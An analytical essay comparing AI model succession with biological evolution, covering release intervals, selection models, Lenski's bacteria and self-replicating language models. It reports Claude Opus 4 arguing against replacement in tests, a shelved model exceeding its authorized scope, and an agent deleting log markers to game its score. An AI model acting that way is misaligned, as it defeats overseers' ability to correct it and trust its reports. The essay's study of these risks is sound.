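When a developer trains a model from scratch, none of its weights need to come from the previous model. The developer reuses text it has already collected and cleaned, training software, and methods that worked last time. OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* that it trained those two models with methods similar to those used for GPT-6 Astra. Astra came out 19 days earlier, but the shared methods make it look more like an older sibling than a parent.

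An older model can also influence a new one through the text it writes. A developer can have the old model solve thousands of problems, then train the new model on the correct solutions. In one form of this, distillation, the new model learns to imitate the old one's answers. Lo and Zhao list both distillation and deployment as ways for AI lineages to replicate.

Through this route, a successor can acquire things its predecessor learned during training. Biologists call the inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian. Genes don't pass on what a parent learns. A woman who learns French at school can teach it to her children, but they aren't born speaking it. Lo and Zhao treat Lamarckian inheritance as a separate mechanism in their companion paper because it produces more change per generation. Individuals improve by learning and pass the improvement on, instead of waiting for selection to spread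 a useful variant that already exists. An M of 25 could therefore represent much more change, or much less, than 25 generations of biological evolution.

People also learn from teachers who aren't related to them, and AI models can likewise inherit from another company's models. In January 2026, Apple announced that it would base its future foundation models on Google's Gemini (Shivam, 2026, *AI in 2026*). If those models also use Apple's own data and methods, they will have ancestors at two companies.

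When a model has several parents, we need to know how old each one was and take the average, rather than use the time since the previous release. Suppose a new model gets half of its inherited training text from a three-month-old model and half from a one-year-old model. The average age of its parents is seven and a half months, which gives an M of 43. If the three-month-old model was the developer's previous release, the release interval would give an M of 108. Outsiders rarely have the information to do this calculation for a real model, and it isn't obvious how to weigh inherited text against inherited code.

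Hendrycks also raises the possibility that AI systems might run the development of new ones. Such an AI would be a parent in the relevant sense only if its successor came to resemble it, for example because it chose training data that rewarded its own habits. Writing the successor's training software would not be enough by itself, just as a dog breeder greatly influences puppies without passing on any of his own traits.

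### Old models beside new ones

A new model rarely ends the use of the old one. When GPT-6 replaced the "Latest" option in ChatGPT's model menu in October 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol stayed available as a separate choice. A third-party list from that autumn, *Anthropic models*, classifies four models as active and nine as legacy. These thirteen include six successive versions of Claude Opus, from 4.5 to 5.5.

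Newer products sometimes use older models. Opus 5.5 routes cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5, according to Last Week in AI (2026). Someone using Opus 5.5 may therefore get an answer from one of its predecessors without asking for it.

Human generations overlap too, since people usually live alongside their parents and often their grandparents. Overlap doesn't rule out counting generations, though it is a problem for a simple model like Lo and Zhao's, in which each individual lives for one generation, reproduces and dies.

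The more important difference is that stored weights don't age. A woman can't have children at 80, but a developer could fine-tune a model that had been in storage for decades as easily as one released last week. The old model would then have a child younger than many of its distant descendants. Some plants come close because their seeds can stay alive in the ground for a long time, but those seeds eventually die.

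Retiring a model is a poor match for death, because its weights can be kept and the model made available again. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of models it uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It retires models because the cost and complexity of offering them rise roughly in proportion to their number. Storing the weights is cheap in comparison, and Anthropic says it wants to be able to make past models available again.

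Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights would not protect them if the company failed, as thezvi points out in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*. He suggests committing in advance to have someone else take over the weights. The promise also doesn't bind Anthropic's competitors.

Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but did not shut it down completely. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, it was the first model to go through the company's full retirement process, which includes interviewing the model about its retirement. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* describes the decision not to shut it down completely as an exception for a popular model, with no similar commitment for later ones.

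A retired model with preserved weights has no running copies, but its operator could start thousands within an hour. Nobody can bring back the Neanderthals, who survive only as scattered fragments of DNA in living people. If extinction means that a population can't come back, fewer models have gone extinct than have been withdrawn.

### Who sets the pace

Developers decide when to release a successor, and they can change their minds. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI released its next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

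This one decision halved M. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra, the 75 days between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra would have contained two releases instead of one, for an average interval of 37.5 days and an M of about 262. OpenAI's technical ability to make models was the same either way. OpenAI may also have reused GPT-6.1 Astra's data or weights, in which case the line of descent runs through a model that doesn't appear in any list of releases.

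Governments can also affect release dates. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for time to assess what the model could do. The public release followed on 9 July. The interval from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 Astra therefore depends on whether it is measured from the preview or the public release. Measuring from the public release gives the shorter interval, 56 days from July to September.

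More delays of this kind are possible. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that on 30 November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for stricter rules and cited their own decisions to pause the testing and release of models that fell short of safety standards.

People also choose when to have children, so deliberate timing alone doesn't make a release unlike a birth. But human parents make that choice themselves, within the few decades biology allows. An AI model has no such role, and developers have so far released successors on their own schedules. Anthropic reports that in fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, especially by a model with different values. When the scenario left no other option, it sometimes took what Anthropic calls concerning misaligned actions. If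 models could act this way outside a test, they would have some influence over the pace of succession and would most likely slow it.

M thus partly reflects business and safety decisions. Extrapolating today's value over a human generation assumes that companies will keep making similar decisions for 27 years.

### Switching a whole user base

ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users when OpenAI released GPT-6, according to Business Today's *OpenAI rolls out GPT 6 to all ChatGPT users with ‘Intelligent UI’*. OpenAI began moving paying customers to the new model on 7 October 2026 and everyone else the next day.

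If GPT-6's share of conversations rose from 1 to 99 percent in two days, the replacement formula would give it a growth advantage of about 4.6 a day, or 1,700 a year. This is more than 800,000 times the advantage of 0.2 percent a year that would let modern humans replace Neanderthals in 4,600 years. The two-day assumption probably overstates the speed, because the rollout was gradual and some people kept using GPT-5.6 Sol.

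The arithmetic is correct, but the growth advantage it gives has no biological meaning. GPT-6 replaced GPT-5.6 because OpenAI changed which model its software loaded, not because GPT-6 left more descendants while the two competed for chips. OpenAI could have reversed the change just as quickly, whereas no one could have reversed the replacement of the Neanderthals in Europe.

Whether this was a replacement depends on what counts as the population. If each model is a population, GPT-6 displaced most of GPT-5.6 within days. In Lo and Zhao's model, both can belong to one lineage, and an instance's offspring are the instances it helps to pay for in the next cycle. By that definition, the GPT lineage passed from one generation to the next, much as a human population replaces all its members about once a century without going extinct.

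The closer parallel to modern humans replacing Neanderthals would be one company's line of models replacing another's. That requires customers to switch, and not all of them follow the latest release. In *AI #197*, from early December 2026, thezvi called GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model but was still mostly using Claude Opus 5.5 because he found the new model less useful in several ways. A provider can't move a rival's customers to its new model, and it doesn't always move all of its own. OpenAI's October change, for example, didn't affect the models used in Codex, its coding tool. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, which lets businesses test a successor before they depend on it.

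Fast succession is therefore weak evidence about how quickly AI could displace people. The exception is that an employer that can already switch its software to a new model overnight might also be able to move a task from its staff to an AI quickly, if the AI can do the task. The speed would come from a decision by whoever controls the work, as it did at OpenAI, and would not depend on M.

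## Whether more generations mean more evolution

A high M might make AI systems evolve faster, though it doesn't make their numbers grow faster or show how quickly they could displace anyone. Hendrycks measures evolutionary time in generations rather than years, and suggests that AI systems could go through millions or billions of generations in one human lifetime.

To fit a million generations into an 80-year life, AI systems would need a new generation every 42 minutes, and a billion would require one every 2.5 seconds. With cycles of three months to a year, the range Lo and Zhao use, 80 years allows only 80 to 320 generations.

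The millions and billions come from Hendrycks's hypothetical scenario of self-modifying AI. Later in the same paper, he makes the milder claim that changes taking thousands of years in nature could take AIs one year. Five thousand years is about 186 human generations, so to fit as many into one year, AI systems would need a new generation about every two days. No company releases flagship models that often, but that pace is much less extreme than a generation every few seconds.

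One of Hendrycks's own examples shows that the number of generations can be a poor measure of change. He describes web browsers as evolving, with bug fixes every week and larger changes from year to year. If each weekly update is a generation, a browser goes through 52 a year, but most of the changes users notice may come from one or two of them.

### How fast a favoured variant spreads

The best support for Hendrycks's claim comes from population genetics, which studies how inherited variants become more or less common. Suppose carriers of a new gene variant average 1 percent more offspring than other people, an advantage geneticists write as s = 0.01. The odds that a randomly chosen copy of the gene is the new variant then rise by about 1 percent each generation.

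The variant's share of the population follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again. The logarithm of the odds is easier to work with because it usually rises in a straight line (Fink and Manhart, 2026, *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*). The slope of the line is s. This is the replacement formula with gene variants in place of populations and generations in place of years.

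In a population of N people, each with two copies of every gene, a new variant starts as one copy among 2N. It has almost taken over when only one copy of the old variant is left. Between these points the logarithm of the odds rises by about 2 ln(2N), so

generations = (2 / s) × ln(2N)

With an advantage of 1 percent and a population of 10,000, this is 200 × 9.9, or about 1,980 generations, which is about 53,000 years for humans. A variant that arose some 50,000 years ago, when modern humans were spreading through Europe, would only now be close to spreading through the whole population. At three-month cycles, 1,980 generations take 495 years, and at one-hour cycles they take 83 days.

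The size of the advantage matters much more than the size of the population. Raising s to 10 percent cuts the number of generations the variant needs from 1,980 to 198. Making the population a hundred times larger instead raises the number to about 2,900.

At the pace of today's releases, a variant with a 1 percent advantage would take 495 years to spread, far longer than anyone has been training AI models. To spread in ten years at three-month cycles, it would need an advantage of about 50 percent per cycle. An advantage that large is plausible where customers can switch models in a day, but selection is then fast mainly because the advantage is large. Hendrycks's argument depends on much shorter cycles.

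### What the conversion assumes

To get from 53,000 years to 83 days, we have to assume that nothing in the formula changes except the length of a generation.

The formula leaves out the wait for a useful variant to appear. Even a useful variant usually dies out by chance while it is still rare. By a standard approximation, a variant with a 1 percent advantage has about a 2 percent chance of surviving this stage, so about 50 such variants have to arise for one to spread. Shorter generations reduce the wait only if each generation produces about as many new variants as before.

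According to Fisher's fundamental theorem, as Hendrycks states it, the rate of adaptation is proportional to the amount of variation. If AI generations became ten times shorter but the variation that selection acts on fell to a tenth, the rate of adaptation per year would stay the same.

Offspring also have to resemble their parents closely. Hendrycks considers the inheritance condition met in AI development if earlier systems influence later ones in any way. That may be enough for some selection, but weak inheritance makes it slow. If developers carry over only a tenth of what made a model successful, the next generation keeps about a tenth of the improvement.

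The variant also has to remain useful until it has spread, which is easier to assume when generations are shorter. The market would have to reward the same trait for 495 years at three-month cycles, but for only 83 days at one-hour cycles. It is hard to think of a feature of today's chatbots that customers will still want in 495 years.

The hardest assumption to accept is that s remains 1 percent when a generation shrinks from 27 years to an hour. Suppose a human variant is advantageous because it helps people survive famines. There may be one or two famines in 27 years, but there is hardly ever one in a given hour.

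### More than 80,000 generations of bacteria

Researchers can use bacteria to test how much evolution many generations produce. In 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski started 12 populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* in flasks of sugar solution, and researchers have kept them going since, with some interruptions. Each day they move 1 percent of each population to a fresh flask, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold and use up the sugar. That is about 6.6 doublings, or generations, a day.

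Barrick's *Return of the coli* (2025) reports that the experiment passed 80,000 generations in August 2024 and 82,500 in November 2025. For humans, 80,000 generations would last about 2.15 million years. Texas Scientist's *A 75,000–Generation Contrast* makes this kind of conversion, comparing the difference between the original bacteria and their descendants to that between our ancestors of 1.5 million years ago and people today.

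This helps readers picture 75,000 generations, but it is a doubtful way to picture the amount of change. The bacteria have become larger, and they start growing as soon as they reach fresh food, while their ancestors took about an hour. Michigan State University's *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU* (2025) reports that Lenski and Jeffrey Barrick, who now runs the experiment, think a new species could emerge one day. Our own ancestors changed from early members of the genus *Homo* into modern humans over a similar number of generations. There is no common scale for comparing a bacterium's changes with an ape's, and the number of generations can't serve as one.

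Researchers in the experiment can measure change precisely because they freeze samples every 500 generations and can later thaw old bacteria to compete with their descendants in the same flask. Fitness is the descendants' growth rate divided by the ancestors'. While the ancestors double five times, descendants with a fitness of 1.72 double 8.6 times and produce about 12 times as many offspring per starting cell.

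Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, tested a curve that an earlier study had fitted to the first 50,000 generations:

fitness = (0.00515 × generations + 1)^0.095

The table shows this curve's values for several numbers of generations. The last two rows go far beyond the data and only illustrate the shape of the curve.

| Generations | Time in the laboratory | Same number of human generations | Fitness |
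|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 10 months | 54,000 years | 1.26 |
| 20,000 | 8 years | 540,000 years | 1.55 |
| 60,000 | 25 years | 1.6 million years | 1.72 |
| 1 million | 410 years | 27 million years | 2.25 |
| 1 billion | 410,000 years | 27 billion years | 4.34 |

Part of this evidence supports Hendrycks. In ten months, the bacteria went through as many generations as humans do in 54,000 years, and they became much better at living in their flasks. They also kept improving, although according to *Microbial Experimental Evolution*, a biologist twenty years earlier might have expected fitness to peak after a few thousand generations. Lenski and colleagues ran more than 1,100 competitions with nine of the populations and found that fitness rose by another 5.1 percent between generations 40,000 and 60,000. A curve that keeps rising had predicted 3.9 percent, and a rival curve that levels off had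 predicted 1.3 percent.

But the gains have slowed. By the fitted curve, fitness rose by 26 percent in the first 2,000 generations, about 50 times as much per generation as between generations 40,000 and 60,000. If AI evolution followed a similar curve, a billion generations would produce less than twice the fitness of a million, so the difference between Hendrycks's millions and billions of generations would matter much less than it appears to.

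Lenski and colleagues describe two reasons for the slowdown. A helpful mutation tends to help bacteria less when they are already well adapted. Helpful mutations also often arise at about the same time in different bacteria. Because these bacteria reproduce without sex, the mutations can't combine in one descendant, so they compete and most die out. The formula for the spread of a variant leaves out this competition.

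AI developers can combine improvements from different models, so the second reason may apply less to AI. The first may also apply less, because biologists usually expect adaptation to continue for longer in a changing environment. Conditions in the flasks are the same every day, while AI companies face new customers, rivals and rules. The exact shape of the bacterial curve is therefore a poor forecast for AI, but the curve does show that a thousand generations can bring very different amounts of change at different times.

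Populations have also changed by different amounts over the same number of generations. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, average fitness rose by 2.5 percent in one population and by 7.6 percent in another. Some populations evolved higher mutation rates early on, which made their fitness rise faster.

The most striking change happened in only one of the 12 flasks. The sugar solution contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food. In 2003, after about 31,000 generations, some of the bacteria in that flask began to eat it, and their population grew so much that the liquid became visibly cloudier. None of the other 11 populations had gained this ability by the time Lenski and colleagues published their results for 60,000 generations. The number of generations is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular change has happened, even one this useful.

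Comparisons with other experiments also suggest that more generations don't necessarily mean more evolution. *A Comparison of Methods to Measure Fitness in Escherichia coli* notes that Lenski's experiment had run for far more generations than any other its researchers knew of, yet some shorter experiments had produced larger gains in fitness. Lenski's bacteria probably had less room to improve, because they live in mild conditions and biologists had been growing their ancestors in laboratories for decades.

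Fitness also measures only competitive success. According to *The stagnation paradox*, the evolved bacteria produce fewer cells than their ancestors when each grows alone. Fast evolution among AI systems could similarly produce models that are better at displacing one another but not more useful or more dangerous to people in every respect.

### How long selection takes in Lo and Zhao's model

We have no comparable experiment with AI, but in a paper on the coexistence of humans and AI, Lo and Zhao modelled how long selection might take to change AI behaviour. The inherited trait in their model is the share of a lineage's instances that help humans in each cycle.

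Lo and Zhao assume that helping reduces an instance's reproduction by a fraction c in a normal cycle. Each cycle also has a probability p of a shock, such as a hardware failure or a coordinated shutdown, that affects the whole lineage at once. People then restore some instances and may favour those that have helped them. Helping works like insurance, because it slows growth in most cycles but saves more of the lineage when a shock occurs.

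In the simplest case, people restore only helpful instances, and the lineage has no other way to recover. If a share f of its instances help people, its average growth per cycle is

growth = p × ln(f × h) + (1 − p) × ln(m × (1 − c × f))

Here h is the number of instances that each helpful instance leaves after a shock, and m is the number that each unhelpful instance leaves in a normal cycle. A lineage that never helps disappears in the first shock, but if shocks are rare, one that always helps grows more slowly than one in which only some instances help. Growth is fastest when f, the fraction of instances that help, equals p / c. For example, if the chance of a shock (p) is 5 percent and helping reduces the number of instances left in a normal cycle by 10 percent (c), growth is fastest when half of the instances help.

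Selection favours the lineage with this share, but other lineages may outnumber it at first. If it starts with z instances for each instance of a rival, where z is less than 1, the expected time to draw level is at least

cycles = ln(1 / z) / (difference in average growth per cycle)

To convert the result to human generations, we divide it by M.

Suppose that the favoured lineage starts with one instance for every 100 in a rival lineage whose instances all help people. In a normal cycle, it grows 5.6 percent more than its rival. In a shock, it keeps half as large a share of its instances as the rival does. Over 20 cycles with one shock, it gains about 40 percent on its rival. On average, it needs at least 276 cycles to catch up, or about five and a half human generations if M is 50. If only three quarters of the rival's instances help, the difference in growth is smaller, and catching up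 takes at least 910 cycles, or about 18 human generations.

Lo and Zhao also simulated what happens when humans stop controlling which AI systems can multiply. They started with 101 types of AI, from completely unhelpful to completely helpful. For 40 cycles, people penalized unhelpful instances and rewarded helpful ones. Then the penalties ended, and selection gradually moved the population towards the share of helpful behaviour that the new conditions favoured. They ran the simulation under three sets of assumptions about shocks, costs and how accurately people reward helpfulness, with 500 random sequences of shocks for the first human generation after control ended.

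With 50 AI generations per human generation (M = 50), the average share of helpful behaviour was still at least 87 percent throughout the first human generation. In the long run it would fall to 48, 38 or 20 percent, depending on the assumptions. The median time to get within 5 percentage points of these values ranged from 600 to 2,200 AI generations, or 12 to 45 human generations, which is about 320 to 1,200 years at 26.9 years per human generation.

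If selection is this slow, people could watch AI systems behave well for decades without seeing what selection would eventually lead to. In Lo and Zhao's example, at least a third of AI behaviour has to help humans for the human population to survive, so a long-run share of 20 percent would be too low. A higher M would bring the change sooner, and at M = 120 the same simulated changes would take about 5 to 18 human generations.

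These figures are illustrative. Nobody has measured the chance of a shock or the disadvantage of helpfulness for a real AI lineage. Lo and Zhao say such quantities are difficult to estimate, and they describe the thresholds in their model as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

Another example in their paper shows how much the result depends on these choices. If helping lowers fitness by 5 percent per cycle and people restore helpful and unhelpful instances equally often, then with rare shocks and M at 50, the ratio of the fully helpful type to the fully unhelpful type falls to about 8 percent of its starting value within one human generation. M is the same as in the simulation, but selection is much faster because the unhelpful type has a larger advantage.

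Lo and Zhao prove in their companion paper that selection can also take arbitrarily long if the best behaviour is rare enough at the start. In the same paper, learning and directed search can reach that behaviour in fewer generations.

### Advantages per cycle and per year

In a footnote to the coexistence paper, Lo and Zhao point out that p and c are measured per cycle. If people only restore AI systems and don't otherwise reward them, selection can't favour a helpful share above p / c. This limit depends on what counts as an AI generation.

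Suppose a shock happens about once every ten years. With one-year cycles, p is 10 percent, and if helping causes a 20 percent loss per cycle, the limit is 50 percent. With three-month cycles, p is about 2.5 percent. If the loss is still 20 percent per cycle, the limit falls to 12.5 percent. But if the 20 percent was a loss per year, it becomes about 5 percent per quarter, and the limit stays close to 50 percent. Calling a quarter a generation doesn't change how any AI behaves, so we need to know whether a loss is per cycle or per year before we convert it.

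The same distinction determines whether shorter generations speed up selection. A 1 percent advantage per three-month cycle equals about 4 percent a year. The table shows how long a variant with this advantage takes to spread through a population of 10,000 at different cycle lengths.

| Length of a cycle | If the advantage is 1% per cycle | If the advantage is 4% per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1,980 years | 495 years |
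| 3 months | 495 years | 495 years |
| 1 day | 5.4 years | 495 years |
| 1 hour | 83 days | 495 years |

If the variant's yearly advantage is fixed, its advantage per generation shrinks in proportion to the generation's length. With one-hour generations, the advantage is about 0.0005 percent per generation, and the variant needs 4.3 million generations to spread. An AI population could therefore go through the millions of generations that Hendrycks describes and change no more than a population with 495 yearly generations.

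Both kinds of advantage occur in bacteria. Fink and Manhart explain that a mutant that grows faster gains a little in every generation, while one that starts growing sooner after reaching fresh food gains only once per feeding. A mutant that doubles every hour and starts six minutes before its competitors gets a head start of about 7 percent at each feeding. In Lenski's experiment, with one feeding and 6.6 generations a day, that would be about 1 percent per generation.

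If researchers moved only 0.01 percent of the bacteria to each new flask, the population would double about 13 times a day. The head start would still be 7 percent a day, so the mutant would take the same number of days to spread but twice as many generations.

The choice of unit also affects experimental results. When Fink and Manhart reanalysed competitions from Lenski's experiment, they found that fitness kept rising whether they measured it per generation or per day. But the 12 populations ranked differently under the two measures at almost every point in the experiment.

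Whether to measure AI evolution in generations or years depends on why some variants leave more successors than others. In Lo and Zhao's model, instances multiply by earning the money and attention needed to run more instances. If one company's models earn 4 percent more per year than a competitor's, releasing a new version every week instead of every quarter doesn't by itself increase that advantage, because each generation has less time to earn money.

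Shorter cycles are more likely to speed up selection when software tests many variants and keeps the best ones. An hour-long test allows hourly selection for anything it can measure, such as how well an agent fixes short programs. Selecting for reliability during a month-long project, or for whether customers renew a yearly contract, takes longer unless a shorter test predicts these outcomes well.

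## Exact copying, heritable variation and selection by developers

AI generations are very short when a generation means starting another copy of a model, which takes only minutes. But copying creates no differences for selection to act on. Most of the changes that make one model better than another come from training a successor, which takes far longer and costs far more.

A language model might still be able to reproduce in a way that uses few resources and is inexact enough for evolution. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) compares five methods of reproduction and tests three of them. In the table, a genome is a text that a parent model writes and that software uses to train the parent's offspring.

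| Method | What the offspring inherits | Source of differences | Cost of one offspring | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the weights | All the weights, exactly | None | Copying a file | Multiplies but can't evolve |
| Train a new model from a genome | The genome | Writing errors | Training a small model | Evolves |
| Copy the weights and change some at random | The altered weights | Random changes | Copying a file | Dies out, stops changing or stalls |
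| Teach a new model | The genome and part of the parent's knowledge | Writing errors | Days of computing | Passes on the genome well and the knowledge badly |
| Copy the weights and fine-tune the copy | The weights and a set of training texts | Changes to the texts | One fine-tuning run | Not tested |

### Small models that evolved

Hintze trained each new model from a genome. The models had about 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters, small enough to train one for every birth. He first followed a line of models for three generations. Each parent had 20 offspring, and 14 or 15 were exact copies. The others all had fatal mutations, because most of the genome was program code and almost any error broke it. He then added text with no function to the genome. A harmless mutation appeared in that text, and all 20 offspring of the mutant inherited it.

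To see whether selection could improve such models, he deliberately started with a population of 100 that copied themselves poorly. About 5.5 percent of the ancestor's offspring were exact copies. Every model was given the same amount of computing, so one that needed less for training could produce more offspring. After 16 generations, 92 percent of offspring were exact copies, and every model that could still reproduce carried the same two mutations.

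A mutation with a 1 percent advantage would need about 920 generations to take over a population of 100 individuals with one genome each, according to the formula for the spread of a favoured variant. These two variants spread so quickly because their advantage was much larger than 1 percent. With the first, the share of exact copies rose from 2 in 24 to 12 in 21.

In an earlier run, Hintze chose parents only by how quickly they reproduced, whether or not their offspring worked. By generation 17, a mutant that barely trained its model filled 99 of the 100 parent slots. Its offspring couldn't reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation. The mutant's generation time, T, was very short, but its growth per generation, R, had fallen to zero.

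Hintze also selected one line of models for success in a simple game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. The line played perfectly after 107 generations, which took an hour and a quarter on one chip, or about 42 seconds per generation. At that pace, about 60 million generations would fit into an 80-year life, well within the range that Hendrycks describes. But the part that evolved to play the game was a table with 64 entries, and the same search without a language model improved about as fast. A system this small can easily go through millions of generations, but the result may not be able to do much.

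Traits that Hintze didn't select for tended to decay. One line carried 100 facts, and after 300 generations it could answer questions about only 84 of them. In the game-playing line, even parts of the copying process got worse, because he chose which offspring to keep only by their game score. A larger model that reproduced by itself might similarly lose habits its developers had trained into it, such as refusing dangerous requests, if those habits didn't help it reproduce.

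### Why random changes to the weights failed

Copying a model's weights and changing a few at random takes hardly more computation than making an exact copy. Hintze ran 400 populations of small models this way for up to 5,000 generations. Their average score in the block game rose from 50 percent to between 57 and 60 percent, then stopped rising. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out because harmful changes accumulated faster than selection removed them.

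In 12 populations, mutations stopped all further mutation. Models that copied themselves exactly never had offspring with new fatal errors, so they displaced relatives that still mutated. Hintze also ran 80 populations in which exact copies could not reproduce, and all of them died out.

Selection usually lowers mutation rates in living things too, since most mutations that have any effect are harmful. But organisms can't eliminate mutation entirely, because copying DNA more accurately takes more time and energy, and chance limits how far selection can lower the mutation rate. Software can make perfect copies, so a line of models that controlled its own copying might soon stop evolving. It could still multiply and be dangerous, since replacing another population doesn't require further evolution.

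Random changes may not fail in every design. These networks had only about 10,000 weights, and the same random changes affected both their game-playing and their ability to reproduce. Hintze leaves open whether someone could design a model that avoids the problem.

### Teaching a real model's successor

For an experiment closer to present AI, Hintze used Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest available language models, with 0.6 billion parameters. Its developers had trained it on about 36 trillion tokens. Repeating that for each offspring would be far too expensive, so he trained a new model on text the original had generated.

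After about 2 billion tokens, the child could pass on the genome almost perfectly. On a set of benchmarks, though, it recovered only about a third of its parent's lead over random guessing. For example, if guessing gives 25 percent on a test and the parent scores 55 percent, a child that recovers a third of the lead would score 35 percent.

If each generation kept a third of the previous one's lead, a great-grandchild would have about 4 percent of the original lead. Hintze measured only one generation but expects further losses in later ones. The child model kept a larger share of the facts in which its parent had the most confidence. Models trained only on other models' writing tend to lose rare information in this way.

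Making this child took about two days on a rented H200, an Nvidia data-centre chip, and cost $100 to $200. Teaching a child with 10 billion tokens would take 10 to 16 days. Training a single generation of a hundred such children on one consumer graphics card would take about four and a half years. A company with thousands of chips could train them in parallel, but Kimi K2 has about 1,700 times as many parameters, and more computing might not solve the problem of lost knowledge. Hintze's best-fitting curve levels off at 41 percent of the parent's lead, although a straight line with no such limit fits his data equally well.

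Size is also a problem, because a model small enough to reproduce by teaching can't yet write the instructions for doing so. Five of the nine flagship models Hintze tried could write a working genome, as could two models with 27 and 31 billion parameters. None of the smaller models he ran on local machines succeeded. Qwen3-0.6B couldn't write one either, so he had to train it to produce a genome written by a much more capable model.

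Hintze therefore considers reproduction by teaching technically and economically infeasible for large models at present. This limits models reproducing by themselves much more than it limits companies releasing successors. A company can add text written by people, which helps prevent the loss of rare information, and can use new data and better training methods.

The untested method, copying the weights and fine-tuning the copy, looks more promising for large models. The offspring would start with everything its parent had learned and could pass on what it learned afterwards. Developers already do much the same when they adapt an existing model for a new purpose. Hintze calls this kind of reproduction Lamarckian, and a theoretical model by Lo and Zhao suggests how much inherited learning could matter.

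### Selection, learning and search

In the model, each individual chooses between two actions, A and B, and only one of them works in any generation. Those who chose it have offspring and the others have none. A lineage in which everyone makes the same choice dies out the first time that choice fails. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run matches its members' choices to the odds, so if A works in 60 percent of generations, 60 percent of its members choose A.

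Suppose the chance that A works rises permanently from 40 to 60 percent. Most of the population still chooses A 40 percent of the time, but one individual in 10,000 belongs to a lineage that already chooses it 60 percent of the time. Lo and Zhao compare three ways for the population to adapt.

- In Darwinian evolution, nobody changes their inherited behaviour, so the population adapts only as the rare lineage outgrows the common one.
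- In Lamarckian evolution, members of the common lineage also learn. Each generation closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap between its behaviour and the best behaviour, and passes the improvement on.
- In agent-directed evolution, they also try out one or more altered versions of their behaviour before learning. An evaluator picks the best version, and the agent decides how many to try.

Lo and Zhao measure poor adaptation by how much growth a population loses compared with the best possible behaviour:

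lost growth = p × ln(p / f) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / (1 − f))

Here p is the chance that A works, and f is the share of individuals who choose it. With p at 60 percent and f at 40 percent, the result is 0.081, or roughly 8 percent of growth per generation.

The table shows how many generations it took on average to eliminate 99 percent of this loss in their simulations. Learning closed a tenth of the remaining gap each generation, and an altered version could close up to half of it.

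| Way of adapting | Generations | Time at three months per generation |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 145 | 36 years |
| Lamarckian | 22 | 5.5 years |
| Agent-directed, one version | 6.2 | 19 months |
| Agent-directed, ten versions | 3.9 | 12 months |

M is 108 in every row, but the slowest population takes 37 times as long to adapt as the fastest. We therefore can't tell how quickly AI traits will change by counting generations. A developer who finds a better training method could speed up the change without releasing models more often. People also learn from one another, so comparing AI learning with human genetic change alone would exaggerate the difference.

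Lamarckian evolution isn't always faster than Darwinian evolution. In the long run, it is faster only if

fraction of the gap closed by learning > 1 − e^(−d)

where d is the better-adapted lineage's initial growth advantage per generation. In this example d is 0.081, so learning has to close more than 7.8 percent of the gap each generation. If it closed only 5 percent, the population would eventually approach the best behaviour more slowly than with no learning at all. Slow learners would become good enough to avoid replacement by the better-adapted lineage while still making mistakes.

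Agent-directed evolution is faster than Lamarckian evolution in the model because it adds search to the same learning process. But the benefit of trying more versions can be small. When no version can close more than half of the remaining gap, trying 10,000 versions per generation is less than twice as fast in the long run as trying one. Testing the versions one after another would also make each generation longer.

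These assumptions favour search, because every altered version moves in the right direction, whereas most mutations in Hintze's early experiment were fatal. The model also leaves out mutation, so the Darwinian population can't produce any new behaviour. The ranking shows how learning and search could speed up adaptation, but the size of the gaps depends on values that nobody has measured for real AI systems.

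### Faster progress towards the wrong target

So far the evaluator has always known the best behaviour. Lo and Zhao also ask what happens when it rewards the wrong one.

Suppose that agents should choose A 60 percent of the time, but the evaluator gives the highest score for choosing it 80 percent of the time. Agents that start at 40 percent move past 60 and approach 80. Their scores improve in every generation, but their loss, by the formula for lost growth, rises from 0.081 to 0.105. If they try more versions, they reach the wrong behaviour sooner.

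Natural selection can eventually correct the mistake in this model, because the small lineage that chooses A 60 percent of the time keeps its better behaviour. With an advantage of 0.105, that lineage would grow from one in 10,000 to half of the population in about 88 generations. If the evaluator's target were 62 percent instead of 80, the error would do much less harm in each generation, but the same change would take about 10,900 generations.

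In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system in which AI agents rewrite their own code, researchers used markers in the agents' logs to detect false claims about using a tool. According to Lo and Zhao, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers. A developer who relied only on the score would have chosen that agent as a parent for the next generation.

### Breeders and ecosystems

Developers choose most of the tests that determine which AI systems get successors. In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned in the journal *PNAS* that this control might not last. They used the term "evolvable AI" for AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve.

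The paper's abstract, as given in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes a breeder scenario, in which people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control weakens. An example of an ecosystem scenario is Tierra, a computer world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites and cheats evolved there without anyone selecting for them.

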